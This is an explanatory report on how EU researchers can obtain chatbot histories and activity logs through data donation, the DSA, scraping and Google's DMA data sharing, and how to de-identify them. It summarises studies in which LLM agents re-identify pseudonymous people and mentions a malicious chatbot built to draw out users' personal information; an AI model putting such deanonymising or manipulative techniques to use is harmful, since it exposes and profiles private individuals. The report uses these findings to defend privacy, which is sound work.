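In data donation, people obtain their own records from a company and give them to researchers. Article 15 of the GDPR gives them the right to access the personal data a company holds about them and to receive a copy. Article 20, on data portability, lets them get a machine-readable copy of the data they provided and pass it on. Where technically feasible, they can also have the company send the data directly to another controller, such as the lab.

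The right to data portability applies only if the company processes the data by automated means and on the basis of consent or a contract. The right of access doesn't have these conditions and covers what the company has inferred about the person, but the copy may be harder for software to read. The company normally has one month to respond to either request and can take two more if the request is complex.

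The participant first requests the data, often through a download tool in the account settings. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory at nearly all the services it examined, but the amount of data varied greatly between services. A comparison of responses from 2018 and 2023 showed that Amazon and Apple had left data out of their 2018 responses. A lab should therefore test the download with its own staff's accounts before recruiting participants.

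The download package from ChatGPT includes the user's conversations, with the time of each message and the model that answered (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026, *Bowling with ChatGPT*). Separate files hold profile details, uploaded documents and the user's ratings of answers. The package can also show what the service recorded about the user, which researchers could hardly learn from conversations that people post online. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used donated packages to study the facts that ChatGPT's memory feature saves for later conversations. They classified over 95% of the saved entries as ones that the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to save.

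The next step is to filter the package, preferably on the participant's own device. A program in the web browser can discard the profile file, replace names and show participants what remains, so that they can delete conversations before sending anything. The lab then never holds the discarded material and need not justify holding it. Because the program reads a file on the participant's device, the lab should ask for consent to that as well. It could argue that this consent is unnecessary because the participant requested the service, but asking is easier.

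How much to filter depends on the research question. The Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* describes Dona, a tool for donating WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram chats that replaces usernames with codes and extracts only the time and word count of each message. These data are enough to study how quickly friends answer one another, but not to train a language model.

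Studies that need the text usually collect far more data. Zaman and Hoque's participants uploaded their full ChatGPT histories, and an automated system then removed names, locations and other identifiers. This protects participants from the researchers who later read the data, but the university's system has already received the unfiltered conversations.

Finally, the participant uploads the filtered package to the lab over an encrypted connection. Because the data come from the data subject, Article 13 requires the lab to give the participant its privacy information by the time it collects the data.

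### Who donates and who drops out

Many people who agree to donate their data never do. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked over 900 German Facebook users for two data packages. Around 80% were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly a quarter of the sample. This is in line with *Can't get enough data?*, which reports that surveys that ask for a donation at the end typically get one from no more than 25% of respondents.

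Three recent collections of chatbot histories show that even a small group can supply a lot of material. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied American undergraduates, while the other two teams recruited participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks.

| Study | Where the donors lived | Donors | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France | 300 | 138,231 |
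| Zaman and Hoque | India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria | 1,252 | 202,590 |
| Ammari and colleagues | United States | 36 | 1,631 |

Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for the conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. Their account of the recruitment, like Zaman and Hoque's, gives the number of donors but not the number of people invited, so the Facebook study is a better guide to how many invitations a lab needs. Chatbot donations may go more smoothly because ChatGPT's download is quick, but they still take effort. In a Dutch study that began in October 2024, a research assistant guided students through the process in person. According to the research infrastructure ODISSEI, each student spent 30 to 60 minutes on it and received a €15 gift card.

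About half of Karnam and colleagues' donors lived in the United States, where they probably had no GDPR rights against OpenAI. They could donate anyway because OpenAI offers its download tool there too. Data donation depends on how companies design their tools as well as on the law, and a company could make its tool worse for people with no legal right to their data.

Donors also differ from the people who drop out. In *Opting in but not Donating?*, researchers asked Germans for their Google search histories during the 2025 federal election. Younger people were more likely both to agree to donate and to complete the donation. Green voters were more willing than others, and Green and FDP voters were more likely to complete the donation, even after the analysis allowed for age, gender and education. A model trained on these searches would have relatively little data on what older people and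 other parties' voters look for.

Differences in donation rates can distort a sample. Suppose a lab invites 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 have asked a chatbot about their mental health. If 15% of that group and 30% of the others donate, the lab gets 300 donors from the first group and 2,400 from the second. The first group then makes up 20% of those invited but only 11% of the donors.

If the lab asked all 10,000 about this before requesting the data, it could give each of the 300 donors a weight of 1.8 when calculating averages. Weighting cannot recover the most private conversations if the people who had them refused. The lab also cannot weight by a characteristic it did not ask about. Ammari and colleagues collected no demographic data beyond what was in the downloads, so they could not say how many of their 36 students studied each subject.

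Researchers introduce some of the selection themselves. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That suited their study of how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, but a test set built from the same data would contain almost nothing from beginners, whom a chatbot may well misunderstand most.

The consent terms can also limit how the data is used later. Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the conversations with third parties and will delete them within three years of the project's end, so other labs can reuse their published code but not their data. A team that wants to share its dataset has to say so in the consent form before the first donation, because more participants would drop out if the team had to ask them again later.

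### Asking a platform under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data once the European Commission has designated them. Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Finally, Access* that Article 40(12) concerns publicly available data, while Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers request non-public data, such as logs of what users saw and records of moderation decisions.

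To become vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need them, and publish their results free of charge. A delegated regulation, with which the Commission filled in the details in 2025, set up an online portal and this procedure:

1. The researcher looks through the platform's data catalogue and applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country or to the one where the platform is established.
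2. The coordinator in the platform's country decides. If the application went to the researcher's home coordinator, that office gives only an initial assessment.
3. If the decision is favourable, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform can ask for changes, which may lead to mediation.
5. The platform provides access, for example through a programming interface or a secure processing environment.

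The platform can suggest how to give access, but under the text on EUR-Lex, the coordinator decides. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of the work and was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025. It accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague applied for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It failed on five of seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data and the time frames. The team did not prove that its members were eligible researchers, although they worked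 full time at two universities, because the documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports that, before the portal opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator they planned to apply within the first year and expected to submit 602 requests in total. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the opening, all the coordinators together had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The gap is large, although the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

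The Commission did not say how many approvals there had been, and no official count appears to have been published by early December. In an undated briefing, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson was still expecting Ireland's first reasoned request.

For public data, researchers apply directly to the platforms. X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters, according to the research blog snurb.info. The Commission has fined X over its duty to provide public data.

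#### Whether AI training fits the purpose

Under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, researchers may use non-public data for the "sole purpose" of studying systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or minors, and assessing what platforms do about them. Bulgaria's regulator, the CRC, quotes this wording in *Data access for vetted researchers*. Making a language model better at summarising messages does not qualify.

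Research on AI can qualify if it concerns such a risk. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch has requested data from Google to find out whether its AI-written search summaries reduce traffic to other websites and so threaten media pluralism. A team could probably also train a classifier to find fraudulent adverts in a platform's data if it needed one to measure how common they are. But Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells researchers to use the data only for such research, so the team could not turn the classifier into a product or keep the adverts as general training data.

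#### Whether chatbots are covered

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties apply by January 2027. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without web search, and that it is unclear whether the designation covers this use. It suggests that the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If so, vetted researchers would have a good argument for requesting data about it.

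A request for ordinary conversations would still be hard to justify in 2027. Researchers would have to show that they need people's actual words to study a systemic risk, and OpenAI could reply that counts by topic would be enough. Other chatbots are outside Article 40 unless the Commission designates them. Email and private messaging do not count as online platforms under the DSA, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging service.

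The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, final since 17 September 2026, do not settle how platforms should share personal data with researchers. They cover moderation, advertising, recommender systems and the protection of minors, but have no section on researchers' access. The only heading that mentions Article 40 refers to Article 40 of the GDPR, on codes of conduct. Until there is guidance, researchers have to apply the GDPR directly. A reasoned request puts the platform under a legal obligation, which should be its legal basis for disclosing the data, but the researchers still need their own legal basis.

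### Collecting public posts

Scraping requires no cooperation from users or platforms, so it is the fastest of the three routes and gives data subjects the least control. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026*, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, cover private bodies that scrape personal data from external websites to train generative AI. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) notes that the guidelines also apply to developers that reuse datasets scraped by others.

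Scrapers can rarely rely on consent, because they have no contact with the people concerned and publishing something online is not consent to its reuse. Most private developers will therefore rely on legitimate interest, which depends partly on what people expect to happen to their posts. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* says that the EDPB accepts that people may now know that others use their posts for AI, but that expectations vary by website. These expectations depend partly on whether the site tries to keep scrapers out, for instance with a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) or a robots.txt file (a list of pages that such visitors should avoid).

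Before collecting anything, the developer should map the sources and filter out categories such as financial or location data. It should also exclude websites that typically hold sensitive information, such as patの forums, and sites that clearly object to scraping. After collection, it should filter the text again, pseudonymise or anonymise what it keeps and, where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* adds steps for accuracy, including preferring well-maintained sources and recording when each page was collected.

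Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* reports that a developer relying on an exception to individual notice must still publish a detailed notice and help people exercise their rights, including by giving them a way to opt out before collection. The opt-out helps only people who hear about the plan before collection starts, and someone who has never heard of the developer is unlikely to visit its website.

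The draft gives developers the most leeway on special categories of data. Scraping almost inevitably picks up some posts about health or religion, most of which will not meet the test for data that people have manifestly made public. The EDPB suggests that the CJEU's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others*, which concerned links in search results, may help. The court held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, a developer that incidentally collects a small amount of sensitive data might not breach Article 9, provided it takes measures to avoid collecting and spreading such data.

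A court might not accept the analogy between a developer and a search engine, because a search engine points to pages that others have published, whereas a developer copies the text and trains a model on it. The EDPB itself calls for a case-by-case analysis. A developer that did not apply the filters could not use the argument.

A public university could rely on its research task instead of legitimate interest, but it would be wise to follow the draft's steps for minimising data.

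The public web has plenty of posts but few of the records that people keep private. It contains some chatbot conversations because several services let users share them through public links. *ShareChat* (2025) collected 142,808 such conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. These users decided to share only after the conversation had ended, so they are less likely to have changed what they wrote to suit an audience. But they chose which conversations to share, and people probably share impressive or funny answers more often than dull or embarrassing exchanges.

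A public link does not always mean that the user wanted everyone to read the conversation. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that in August 2025 researchers found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had shared these conversations inadvertently, and some contained passport numbers and medical records. A lab that collects shared links should therefore not assume that users have manifestly made the sensitive parts of their conversations public.

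### The route the invented lab took

The lab used data donation. Suppose it invited 5,000 adults, of whom 2,400 agreed and 1,000 donated both their chatbot history and their app logs. Each volunteer downloaded their chatbot history and opened it in the lab's browser tool, which discarded the profile file and let them delete conversations. They then uploaded the rest, an average of 200 conversations each. For the app logs, they installed a research app that asked for consent before it read the phone's usage history.

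One in five of the people invited took part fully, a respectable rate for such a demanding request. A reviewer should still ask what the lab knows about the other 4,000, especially the 1,400 who agreed and then dropped out. If they stopped because the download was confusing, the data may underrepresent people who are less comfortable with technology, whose requests may also be harder for a chatbot to interpret. If they stopped after seeing their old conversations in the browser tool, the data probably underrepresent conversations about private subjects.

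An application under Article 40 would have given the lab no data by December 2026, because OpenAI's duties had not yet begun. Even in 2027, the lab's question about misinterpreted requests would not concern a systemic risk unless the lab narrowed it, for example to dangerous misunderstandings about medicines. The lab might then obtain conversations from people who would never volunteer, which would be valuable. But it could not pass them to the US company for product development, and it would be very unlikely to get permission to publish 2,000 of them. It would also not get the app logs, because they are on the volunteers' phones.

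The lab could have scraped a similar number of conversations from shared links within weeks, but it would have had no matching app logs, little idea who wrote them and no practical way to ask those people about publication. It might still use a few hundred shared conversations as a second test of whether a model fine-tuned on the volunteers' data also works for people who did not volunteer.

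## Removing identity from text and activity logs

A volunteer who deletes her most private conversations before donating the rest usually leaves in many details about herself. A lab can remove these in several ways, and each damages the data differently. Suppose a volunteer typed this to a chatbot: "I'm Ilse Brandt, I teach cello in Bruges, and I missed the 7:42 train again on 3 March."

| Technique | What becomes of the message | What it destroys |
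|---|---|---|
| Masking identifiers | "I'm PERSON, I teach cello in PLACE, and I missed the TIME train again on DATE." | Natural wording, and any detail the answer depends on |
| Replacing them with invented ones | "I'm Nora Claes, I teach cello in Ghent, and I missed the 8:15 train again on 9 April." | The truth of the details |
| Generalising | "I teach music in Belgium, and I missed a morning train again in spring." | Precision |
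| Publishing only what many people share | Nothing, because nobody else wrote this sentence | Everything rare |
| Differential privacy | No message, only a figure such as "about 310 volunteers mentioned missing a train" | Exact figures and rare facts |
| Synthetic records | "My bus didn't turn up and I'm late for a lesson. Can you write an apology?" | The link to a real event, and often the facts |

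### Masking and replacing identifiers

A masking tool replaces each identifier it finds with a label. According to *CAMP* (2026), modern tools typically combine two methods. Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. Named-entity recognition uses a model to find the names of people, places and organisations. Neither method is designed to detect a description that fits only one person, such as "the only cello teacher at my school".

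The most important measure of a tool that detects identifiers is recall, the share of identifiers it finds. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector that runs on a laptop, so a lab can mask text without sending it to anyone (OpenAI, 2026). It marks eight kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and passwords. In OpenAI's tests, its recall was 98% on a standard set of invented examples but 79.5% on invented legal and medical questions, which differed from its training data. Further training on a tenth of the available legal and medical examples raised recall on those questions to 96%. Recall was only 58% for identifiers that appeared without a clue such as "my landline number is". This result matters for chat data because people often paste text into a chatbot without explaining it. OpenAI also states that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

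Other evaluations are less encouraging. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent comparison, the filter did best on structured, invented data, scoring up to 0.855 out of 1. GPT-4o, a general language model, led on medical, legal and financial text, but scored only 0.58 to 0.70. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio, Microsoft's widely used free tool, found just 7% of the most sensitive details, while two language models found 74% and 77%. A lab should therefore ask for a tool's recall on the kinds of detail that could do most harm, because a tool can score well overall and still miss them.

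Even aggressive masking can leave identifiers visible. *ReCoPII* (2026) tested masking tools on 404 documents. Tools that masked everything they detected hid at least part of 96% to 99% of the harmless mentions but left 13% to 14% of the identifiers at least partly visible. When GPT-4o-mini was given three examples and decided which detections to mask, it hid only 28% of the harmless mentions but exposed 24% of the identifiers.

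WildChat is a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its creators automatically removed names and email addresses before publishing it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that other researchers then found sensitive data still in it, and the creators removed more.

Replacing identifiers with invented ones makes a detection tool's mistakes harder to exploit. If the tool replaces 98 of 100 names with labels such as "[NAME]", the two it missed stand out. If it uses invented names instead, a reader cannot easily tell which two are real. The text also stays natural, which helps when training a model on it. As with labels, each invented name must stay the same throughout a conversation. A careless substitution can also spoil the content, for example by changing Bruges to a town with no station in a question about trains.

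### What the remaining words reveal

Long before language models, researchers and journalists had shown that removing names is not enough to prevent identification. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one user from her searches. In a 2008 study, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using just a few of each person's ratings.

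Identifying people from anonymized records used to require structured data or a patient investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that language models can now do it cheaply with ordinary text. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and had an AI agent with web access try to name each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, for $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden, so the success rate would probably be lower for most pseudonymous users.

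In a larger test, the same team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. Their method found 45% of the matches at 99% precision, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. They also compared film discussions in different parts of Reddit. At 90% precision, they could match 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Volunteers may therefore be easier to re-identify when a lab holds 200 conversations from each of them.

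Interviews resemble chatbot conversations more than forum posts do. In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified 9 of 33 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 (3.4%) for which repeated searches pointed to the same person. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, but they still suggest that scientists are easier to identify than other professionals, because scientists describe projects that they have also published. A volunteer with a common job and little presence on the web is much safer.

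Wen and Li compared defences using interviews whose subjects' identities they knew. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then selected 143 whose subjects had already been identified by at least one of 12 model configurations. They edited these interviews in different ways and ran the models again.

| Edit | Text changed | Average share identified |
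|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Masking names with Presidio | 0.4% | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.5% | 46% |
| Removing passages that a model had learned to recognise from earlier attacks | 2.6% | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% |

After masking, at least one model still identified the subject of 85% of these interviews. The rates are high partly because Wen and Li chose interviews whose subjects models could identify, so the differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves. False details worked best, but Wen and Li inserted them using a list of true facts about each person, which a lab would rarely have. Several models also treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. False details could also lead someone to accuse an innocent person of writing the text.

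*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes the difficulty data holders face. The researchers had participants' consent to share their chats after anonymisation. They could easily replace addresses with labels, but had no equally simple way to anonymise a career history that included a promotion in 2018, a popular online course in 2020 and a new job in industry in 2023.

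A reader may be able to link conversations by the same author without knowing who the author is. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) matched anonymous conversations to earlier ones whose authors were known. They set their method to wrongly match 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 software developers who used coding assistants. Among 500 to 1,500 WildChat users, the figure was at most 10%, so a match in that collection would be weak evidence by itself. Tools that rewrote the text to disguise its style made little difference.

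Such matching makes it riskier to share conversations with a company that runs the volunteers' chatbot. Pham and colleagues also grouped conversations by author much better than chance, so deleting participant codes does not reliably prevent someone from linking a volunteer's conversations.

Text that nobody can trace to its author may still let a reader profile that person. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess those facts from the remaining messages. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It mistook half of the women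 for men and did not place anyone aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Masking names therefore does not prevent the harm that correct or incorrect guesses can cause.

### Making logs coarser and dropping rare items

Activity logs contain few names, but their exact times and places can identify people just as well. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that knowing where someone was at four points in time was enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Generalising, which replaces exact values with broader ones, makes each observation less distinctive.

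Suppose each of 1,000 volunteers opens a banking app once a day, at a random time within 16 waking hours. A colleague who saw Ilse open hers at 14:07 could search the logs for that minute and would expect to find about one other match (999 ÷ 960). A second sighting on another day would almost certainly leave only Ilse. If the logs gave only the hour, about 62 others would match the first sighting (999 ÷ 16), about four would match both, and an expected 0.2 would match a third as well. Generalising times to the hour therefore helps a lot against someone who knows one or two facts, but the benefit gradually disappears in a long record, which can be matched against more sightings. A lab can counter this by releasing a few weeks of logs per volunteer instead of six months.

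Whether hourly data is detailed enough depends on the research question. It would still show whether people use their phones late at night, but not how quickly they respond to notifications.

Generalising also works on text, as long as the chatbot's answer does not depend on the exact detail. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) removed 135 of 152 names but only 14 of 22 ages in the WildChat prompts it analysed, and generalised or kept the rest. The sample of ages is small, but the difference makes sense because a chatbot can usually help without knowing someone's name, whereas advice about pensions depends on age.

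A lab can also publish only items that many people share, such as apps that at least 50 volunteers used or searches that at least 50 people typed. Google is to apply a similar threshold to the search data it shares with rivals. The lab must count people, not occurrences, because someone may search for their own name 50 times. It must also remove the links between each person's items, because even a combination of 30 popular apps can be unique to one person. This method protects people well from being exposed by a single rare item, but it removes unusual searches, which are often the ones a search engine handles badly. It is almost useless for conversations, because hardly any two people write the same long message.

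### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the fact that their data went into a result. It is a property of the procedure that produces the result, which must include some randomness. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results and whichever of the two datasets comes first,

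P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and the figures below assume it is zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Ilse's data are in the study. If ε is 0.1, the published result can raise that estimate to 52.5% at most. If ε is 1, the maximum is 73%. If ε is 10, the maximum is 99.995%, so the guarantee is very weak, although the real risk may be much lower.

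Simple counts lose only a modest amount of accuracy. The lab could count the volunteers who mentioned missing a train and add random noise, typically about 1/ε in size. With ε at 1, a true count of 310 might come out as 309 or 312. The same noise would make a count of two almost useless, as intended.

Training a model this way is harder. As Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, explain, the usual method limits how much each training example can change the model at each step, then adds noise. If each example is one conversation, the guarantee covers one conversation. Ilse donated 200, and removing her from the dataset removes them all. In the worst case, the limits multiply:

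e^ε × e^ε × … (200 times) = e^(200ε)

An ε as low as 0.1 per conversation therefore guarantees only an ε of 20 for Ilse, which allows a result to be 485 million times as likely with her data as without them. A reader might not be able to tell whether she ever asked about a particular illness, but still learn that she plays the cello, because she mentions it in dozens of conversations.

The lab can instead treat everything from one volunteer as a single unit and limit its combined influence. This leaves 1,000 units instead of 200,000, so a simple average over all the conversations would need 200 times as much noise for the same ε. Even then, the guarantee would not fully cover a colleague whom several volunteers mention. When a paper reports a value of ε, a reviewer should first check whether it applies to a message or to a person.

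### Synthetic records

A lab can produce synthetic text by training a generator on real records and having it write new ones. The new records need not correspond to real people, but the generator can memorise passages from the real records and repeat them. Unless the lab trained the generator with differential privacy, it should check the output as carefully as it would check real text.

Liu and colleagues tested how much knowledge survives this process. They wrote roughly 200,000 texts about fictional creatures, so that the answers could not be in any model's earlier training data, and tested facts that each appeared in about 200 texts. They also ran the test on recent news. The figures below are for a generator and a tested model that each had 4 billion parameters, which is fairly small.

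| What the tested model learned from | Correct answers, fictional creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1% | 14% |
| The real texts | 96% | 70% |
| Synthetic texts without a privacy guarantee | 93% | 66% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 14% | 21% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 4% | 6% |

Synthetic text without a privacy guarantee was nearly as useful as the original. With ε at 10, already a weak guarantee, most of the knowledge was lost, and the model did worse on the news questions than it did with no new training. The private texts still resembled the originals in style and subject, and the overall similarity score for the fictional texts fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. A lab that checks only whether its synthetic data look realistic could therefore miss the loss.

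A lab may only want a model to learn how people phrase requests, which is less demanding than learning facts. Results for that purpose are mixed. *DP-RFT* (2026) compared two private methods of imitating WildChat conversations. One matched overall message lengths more closely, but the other better reproduced the contrast between short questions and long answers. *SynBench* (2025) found that synthetic text rarely matched real data even without a privacy guarantee, and that no private method was best on every dataset. For research on misunderstandings between people and chatbots, rare and odd exchanges matter most, but differential privacy is designed to suppress whatever is peculiar to a few records.

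### What the lab's detector misses

If 20,000 of the invented lab's 200,000 conversations contain one identifying detail each, and its detector finds 98% of those details, 400 conversations will still contain one. If recall on real chats were 79.5%, as in OpenAI's legal and medical test, 4,100 would. A miss is also more likely when a conversation contains several details. If each of the 20,000 conversations contained five, and the detector had an independent 98% chance of finding each one, it would miss at least one detail in almost 10% of them, or about 1,900.

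If the lab drew its 2,000 test conversations at random from the masked collection, about four would contain one of the 400 missed details. The chance that none did would be about 2%.

A quick look would probably not reveal the problem, because only 1 in 500 masked conversations contains a missed detail. Someone who read 500 at random would have a 37% chance of finding none, and the lab would have to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The lab can learn more by measuring the detector's recall directly. If two people mark every identifier in 3,000 unmasked conversations, they should find about 300, and the detector would miss about six of them. They should report the misses by type and language, since a tool that handles German names well may fail on Turkish ones.

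Cheaper checks can find errors that a random sample misses:

- Search the masked text for the volunteers' names, email addresses and home towns, which the lab already has on file.
- Run a second detector of a different kind and read the passages where the two disagree.
- Have someone who did not do the masking try to identify volunteers in a sample, then compare the guesses with the key. This should happen on the lab's own computers, because typing a conversation into a search engine discloses it.

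The EDPB expects a lab that claims to have anonymised data to document these tests and keep the records. It also warns against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in them are still identifiable, so the lab should tell volunteers that it has masked their conversations but that some risk of identification remains.

For fine-tuning, the lab should replace identifiers with consistent invented ones. This preserves the wording the model has to learn from, and the remaining errors do limited harm if only a few approved researchers can open the files. The lab should still treat the files as personal data. Private synthetic text would probably lose the misunderstandings the lab wants to study. The reduced logs for the second university should cover only a few weeks.

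A published test set needs much stricter treatment, but it is small enough for people to edit by hand. The lab could take only two conversations from each volunteer, so that no one's record is long. An editor would change the job, town, family and dates in each conversation while keeping the misunderstanding. This would take about 333 hours at the same pace as rewriting the pasted emails. A second person should then check every edited conversation, because checking a sample cannot establish that all of them are safe. The lab should also run several models on the original and edited versions. If a model that did well on the originals does badly on the edited versions, the editing has changed what the test measures.

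## How Google's search logs are to be anonymised for rivals

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on competition in digital markets, requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and what they do with the results. Google must anonymise any personal data about the people who searched. The European Commission's decision C(2026) 5091 of 16 July 2026 sets out how, and is the most detailed official decision on sharing activity logs in the EU. Google has challenged it in court.

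### What Google has to share

The article covers query, view, ranking and click data. Suppose someone near Bruges searches for "cello bow repair" on a phone.

| Data type | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The words typed, any correction, and the language, device and location | "cello bow repair", in English, on a phone, in the Bruges area |
| View | What the results page showed | Ten links, a map and an advert |
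| Ranking | Where each item stood on the page | A violin shop came third |
| Click | What the person opened, in what order and for how long | The violin shop for four seconds, then the sixth link for three minutes |

A rival could learn from this search that the violin shop was probably a poor result. Desfontaines gives another example in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. He searched for "grand prix" and then for "grand prix attack", a chess opening, which shows that some people who search for "grand prix" are not looking for the motor race. Desfontaines is a privacy engineer who used to lead a team of anonymisation consultants at Google, and the Commission paid him to help design the new method.

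### Why Google's own filter left so little

Google has offered rivals a dataset since March 2024. PPC Land, which has summarised most of the Commission's reasoning, reports that Google shared a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld figures for any result that fewer than five signed-in users had seen in a quarter. Google told the Commission that the two thresholds removed 90% to 100% of unique queries (counting each wording once) and 30% to 40% of all searches.

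An invented set of 115 searches, each by a different signed-in user, shows how the two figures can differ so much:

| Query | People who typed it | Shared? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather bruges | 75 | Yes | Very little, because its own users ask this too |
| cello teacher bruges | 22 | No | Which small local websites people choose |
| why does my cello buzz | 11 | No | Which explanations people stay to read |
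| cello bow rehair price | 6 | No | That "rehair" has nothing to do with hairdressers |
| cello on train belgium rules | 1 | No | Which page answers a question it has never seen |

The filter removes four of the five wordings but only 40 of the 115 searches, or 35%. It is most likely to remove rare queries because the threshold applies to the whole text, and each extra word makes it less likely that 30 people will type the same thing. A small search engine also has the least data of its own on these queries. According to Desfontaines, 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it.

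By July 2026 the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample. Besides the filter, the age and price of the data probably discouraged buyers. The data were on average four and a half months old on delivery, and a full quarterly dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Desfontaines nevertheless considers the anonymisation method the biggest problem with the offer.

### The new technical measures

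The Commission's main change is to test the parts of a query instead of the whole. As PPC Land and Desfontaines describe the method, Google has to process each day's searches in five steps:

1. Remove identifiers. Google deletes account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and the time of day, but keeps the date. It also deletes the web addresses of adverts. Recipients get separate searches in random order, not anyone's search history.
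2. Remove queries with rare parts. Software splits each query into single words and recognisable items such as full names, street addresses and phone numbers. Google can share the query only if more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area (EEA) have included each part in a search within a 13-month period. A part that qualifies stays on the approved list for five years.
3. Remove long queries, which are more likely to contain text pasted from a private document. The limit for each language is the length that 95% of unique queries stay below. For English, it is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
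4. Make the other details coarser. Google replaces the location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day from the same region, in the same language and on the same type of device. If there are fewer, Google gives only the country, and if there are still fewer than 1,000, it deletes the search.
5. Reconnect a few searches. Google can link up to three searches by the same person if each one refines the last, as when someone types "cello bow" and then "cello bow repair".

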